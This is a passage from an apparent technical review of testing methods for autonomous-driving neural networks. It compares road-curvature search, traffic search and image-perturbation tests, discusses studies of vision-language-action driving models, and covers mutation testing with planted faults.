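| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 drives and the original completed one. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with three drives per condition. It is also clearer evidence that altered images help than the retraining results in the 2025 benchmark of image perturbations, where the extra images came from new roads. Here the altered images came from the same drives as the originals, so the network saw no new places. The retrained network still had twice as many training images, and a control trained on unaltered duplicates would show whether that mattered.

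Training and testing took place on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars. The result therefore shows that the retrained network handles glare and raindrops on the street it was trained on, but driving on a new street could be harder.

The same drives also allow a check on the artificial weather. The glare filter made the original network fail at strengths 3 to 5, and real glare made it fail on all three drives. With the raindrop filter, the network completed the route even at full strength, but with real raindrops it failed every time, between 35% and 61% of the way along. The filter drives used a shorter route, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, testing with the raindrop filter alone would have missed these failures.

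## What road changes and image changes each expose

Most of the experiments described so far change only the road or only the image. Moghadam and colleagues ran their road search always on a clear day with the sun overhead, and the contests also used a sunny day. Image tests usually alter what the camera sees on roads that the network can already drive. A network could therefore pass both kinds of test and still leave its lane on a sharp bend in fog.

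### Experiments that change both

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) extends the software behind the 2025 benchmark of image perturbations so that one search covers both roads and images. Four numbers define each test: the number of turns, the road's average curvature, the type of perturbation and its strength. The tool builds the road and alters every camera frame while the driving network drives for 30 seconds. It scores the run mainly on the car's average and largest distance from the lane centre, and a variant of NSGA-II picks the next tests. The tool works with the Udacity, Donkey Car and CARLA simulators. The only driving model in the paper is a version of DAVE-2 that controls steering and throttle.

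An evolutionary search needs similar values to be placed close together, but fog, noise and false colours have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how much they disturbed the driving, running each at five strengths on ten roads, for 2,450 tests in total. They report no results from the combined search, so there are no failure counts for roads, images or combinations, and no evidence on whether road and image changes interact.

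The ranking also assumes that the same perturbations do the most harm on every road. If fog mattered only on sharp bends, its rank would depend on the road, and a single ranking would misdirect the search on the roads where the combination matters. The ten roads were also gentle. Their sharpest turns have a radius of about 41 metres (35 degrees over 25 metres), while several road generators allow a radius of 14 metres.

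In the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested DAVE-2 on two sets of roads in Udacity, which gives something close to a two-by-two comparison. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

| | Clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten roads the network could drive in clear images | 100% | 54% | 30% |
| Other roads, some very unlike the training roads | 64% | 14% | 35% |

If the road and the weather caused failures independently, the success rate on the second set would be 35% in fog (0.64 × 0.54) and 19% in snow. Based on the actual figures, the combination seems worse than expected in fog and better in snow. These comparisons mean little, because the two rows come from differently trained networks. The first row also uses image filters, averaged over five strengths, while the second uses the simulator's own weather.

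In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured how changes in driving conditions combine. They tested driving networks in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, and changed up to three of five conditions at once: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Moving from the countryside to the city lowered success by about 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Making both changes lowered it by only 29%, although two independent drops of 31% would give about 52%. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%.

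One network's results make the city result look less like an interaction. The network was trained on rural summer days and succeeded in every test under those conditions, in 92% of tests in the countryside at night, in 61% in the city by day and in 85% in the city at night. The city was apparently easier in the dark, and Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring out useful edges. A simpler explanation is that the daytime streets may have been harder, since VISTA needs a recording for each condition and the day and night tests probably used different streets. The test conditions also don't include how sharply the road bends.

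*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) introduces Foresee, a traffic-testing tool. Its developers ran it in one setting with fog, heavy cloud and rain, but left out its other mutations there to isolate the effect of the weather. PerturbationDrive therefore seems to be the only tool that searches over road curvature and image changes together, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the two interact.

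### A failure that needs both changes

An invented example shows how a failure can depend on the combination. Suppose a steering network follows most of the bend it sees and also steers back when the car drifts from the lane centre. The car holds a steady position in a bend when its path curves as much as the road does:

(1 − m) κ + k × offset = κ, so offset = m κ / k

Here κ is the road's curvature, m is the share of the bend that the network misses, and k is the strength of its correction, in curvature per metre of drift. In clear images, m is 0.1 and k is 0.01. Fog hides the road further ahead, which raises m to 0.2. It also makes the lane lines fainter, which halves k to 0.005.

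| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend (radius 200 m, κ = 0.005) | 0.05 m | 0.2 m |
| Sharp bend (radius 20 m, κ = 0.05) | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |

In a lane 4 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide starts to cross the line when it is 1.1 metres off centre. The car fails only when a sharp bend and fog occur together, which puts half of it outside the lane. Without either, the offset is 0.05 metres. The bend alone adds 0.45 metres and the fog alone adds 0.15, so a tester who added the two effects would predict an offset of 0.65 metres, well below the 1.1 metres needed to cross the line. The real offset is 2 metres, about three times the prediction, because the two effects multiply.

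A road search in clear images would record 0.5 metres without reporting a failure, and an image test on a gentle road would record 0.2 metres. A model-level test could miss the problem even with images from the sharp bend. If the recorded car is in the middle of the lane, fog changes the network's chosen curvature by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per metre. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, that is about 0.8 degrees at the front wheels, within a tolerance of 1 degree. The weaker correction would not show up at all, because a centred car needs no correction.

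Testing every combination of 32 perturbations, five strengths and 100 roads takes 16,000 runs, or more than a week at 40 seconds each. A faster plan is to alter images only on the roads where the car came closest to leaving its lane in clear images. This works if the effects multiply as they do here, but it would miss a perturbation that mainly causes trouble on straight roads.

*Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) measured a combined effect of scene and image change in current driving models, using road users instead of bends. It tested three vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on a network pretrained on images and text and output a planned path. A patch of glare or lens dirt was placed either over a road user in the car's path or at the same height elsewhere in the picture. The patch had almost no effect on the plans unless it covered the road user. When it did, AutoVLA and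 Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or drove faster, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. A test that damages a random part of the image, or uses scenes with nobody in the way, would rarely find this effect.

A patch over a pedestrian removes information the model needs, so these failures are not simple misreadings. Still, speeding up is hard to defend, because a driver who cannot see part of the road should slow down. Safety hardly changed when only the newest frame was damaged and the earlier ones still showed the road user.

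### The three families side by side

| | Road search and mutation | Traffic search | Image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Shape of the road | Movements of other road users | Camera or laser-scanner data |
| Test oracle | Share of the car outside its lane | Collisions, broken traffic rules | Change in the output, or lane departure if the system drives |
| Typical failures | Entering bends too fast, cutting corners, understeering | Reacting late to cut-ins, failing to give way | Wrong steering in fog, glare or unusual colours |
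| Cost per test | Roughly 15 to 80 seconds | Similar on simple roads, up to 30 minutes in a rich simulator | Milliseconds on a recorded image, as much as a road test if the system drives |
| Main source of false alarms | Bends that no real road has or few cars can follow | Crashes that the other driver caused | Edits that hide the road or change the correct action |
| What it cannot reveal | Errors with traffic, junctions or bad visibility | Trouble with road shapes missing from the map | On recorded images, whether an error builds up or the car recovers |

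Some kinds of test do not apply to some systems. For example, image changes cannot affect BeamNG.AI, which has no camera. DAVE-2 ignores other vehicles unless it was trained to respond to them, so its designers would learn little from a crash in a traffic search.

### Do the findings hold for current driving models?

Most of the evidence on road shapes, and much of it on image changes, comes from DAVE-2. Current models are far larger and start from pretrained networks, which seems to help. In Mallak and Maalouf's experiment, small networks that used features from a pretrained image model succeeded in 84% to 89% of tests under changed conditions, compared with 40% for an ordinary convolutional network. The most successful version needed more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that driving systems built on vision-language models withstand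 most sensor corruptions better than other systems, but still not well enough.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six driving models, three of them VLA models, respond to the right things. They took recorded scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edits to each. One painted the pedestrian out, and the other darkened the image, tinted it blue and added noise to imitate night. They then compared the models' plans for the next 2.5 seconds. Removing a pedestrian who is in the way should change the plan a lot, and changing the light should change it very little.

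For every model, removing the pedestrian moved the plan less than half as far as changing the light did. In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian removed came within a metre of the pedestrian's position. With the pedestrian present, the plan avoided them in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. Yang and colleagues counted a plan as avoiding the pedestrian if it moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance. This standard is lenient, since braking at about 0.5 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, moves a plan by that much.

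The 1.9% avoidance rate warrants caution. In most of the recordings the car was standing still, so the team told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. Models that also use earlier frames therefore received images that contradicted the stated speed. At the recorded speeds there was one avoidance in 53 cases, which is the same rate but a tiny sample. The test is also open-loop, so the car never follows the plan, and the test doesn't count braking that a model would have begun half a second later, when the pedestrian was closer.

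The lighting result also depends on the metamorphic relation. Many people drive more slowly at night, so a changed plan is not always an error. But three of the models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the darkened images, which is much harder to justify. A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of those images, so the filter usually had not hidden the pedestrian.

Before testing on Singapore scenes, Yang and colleagues recorded seven predictions based on scenes from Boston, where traffic drives on the opposite side. Four of them held. The light still mattered more than the pedestrian for every model, and the models ranked in much the same order on two other measures, but the exact scores shifted. Testers can therefore probably reuse a ranking from one city in another, but not a failure rate.

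Accuracy on clear images is still a poor guide to robustness. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored four-second plans from 11 current models, counting differently trained versions separately. In 17 of the 55 pairs, the model that scored higher on clear images scored lower in artificial snow. The models also differed greatly in sensitivity to image changes. Halving the brightness lowered AutoVLA's score by 9 points out of 100 and that of the larger ReCogDrive model by half a point.

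Fu and colleagues also found a limit to retraining on altered images. Training on blurred and dimmed images cut the average loss under those two changes from 2.2 points to 0.4. Under changes absent from training, nearly all of the gain came from motion blur, which closely resembles the blur used in training. This adds to the doubt about DAVE-2's gains in simulated weather, because its extra training had included fog and snow filters.

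Other failures of current models are unrelated to image quality. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one adds a single unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of the usual pedestrian. Across seven models, the added element lowered the success rate by 22.8% on average. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene still completed 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to complete.

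One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, uses no camera and receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator. Its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. Image changes could not have exposed these failures, because the model had the correct positions and still planned badly. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models all failed, including one with a laser scanner, and one of the camera-based models planned a path along the road in the picture.

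None of these studies varies road curvature. It is still unknown whether current models share DAVE-2's trouble with sharp bends, but researchers could use the existing road generators to find out.

### Why failure counts are a poor yardstick

Failure counts for the three families measure different things, even when each family is given the same time. Three hours allows about 270 road tests with BeamNG.AI, or 360,000 altered images at 30 milliseconds each. One second of bad steering can count as 30 failures in image tests but only one in a road test. The counts also depend on a threshold that the tester chooses, such as DeepTest's error limit.

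Weak tests can hide faults, as well as false failures inflating the failure count. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive through without doing anything, so it passes the test whether or not it detected the light.

Li and colleagues found that most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked two properties that testers usually expect. The first, rationality, means that a system that passes a hard test also passes an easier one of the same kind. The second, determinacy, means that a system that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. A car that handles a sharp bend in thick fog may therefore still fail on a gentler bend in thin fog, so a search that finds no failures among the hardest tests does not show that the system would pass the easier ones.

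### Planting faults instead

Mutation testing instead compares the families of tests by how many planted faults each exposes. Every family runs against the same faults, and ten failures caused by one fault count once.

In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes planting faults in the messages that pass between the modules of a driving stack. For example, a fault could delete the vehicle in front from the perception module's output between seconds two and three of a test. Shin wants testers to derive the faults from a formal safety analysis, so that each one represents a real hazard. The paper contains no experiments.

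Shin distinguishes two levels of detection. A test kills a fault weakly if the faulty system's steering or throttle differs from the original's, and strongly if the faulty system also breaks a safety rule that the original kept. If no test reveals a difference in steering or throttle, the tester treats the fault as harmless and leaves it out of the score.

Calling a fault harmless when no test exposes it would be unfair in a comparison between families of tests. A fault that deletes the vehicle in front has no effect on an empty road, so a tester who ran only road tests would call it harmless and report a perfect score. A fair comparison would pool the tests from all families before deciding which faults are harmless.

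The invented faults below show what such a comparison could reveal. The image tests here use recorded images.

| Planted fault | Road search in daylight | Traffic search in daylight | Image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering acts 0.3 seconds late | Likely to find it | May find it | Misses it, because nothing is driving |
| Training data without night images | Misses it | Misses it | Likely to find it |
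| Vehicle in front missing for one second | Misses it | Likely to find it | Misses it if the output is wrong in both images |

The choice of faults can also favour one family of tests. Message faults imitate the perception errors that image changes are meant to cause, so if a fault has already deleted the vehicle, altering the image adds nothing. A fair measure of image tests would need faults inside the network or its training data, as in the second row. Shin considers such faults insufficient for a whole driving stack, but a single network like DAVE-2 has no modules that exchange messages.

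Random variation between runs would make almost every fault seem weakly killed, so Shin suggests statistical thresholds. These make detection slow. If the original system fails a test in 10% of runs and the faulty one in 30%, a tester needs about 60 runs of each to tell them apart reliably, which takes about 80 minutes for one fault on one road.

It is also unclear whether planted faults are good substitutes for real ones. In ordinary software, experiments suggest that tests that catch simple planted faults also catch more complicated real ones. Shin notes that nobody has checked this for driving systems, and that checking it would require a public catalogue of their real faults.
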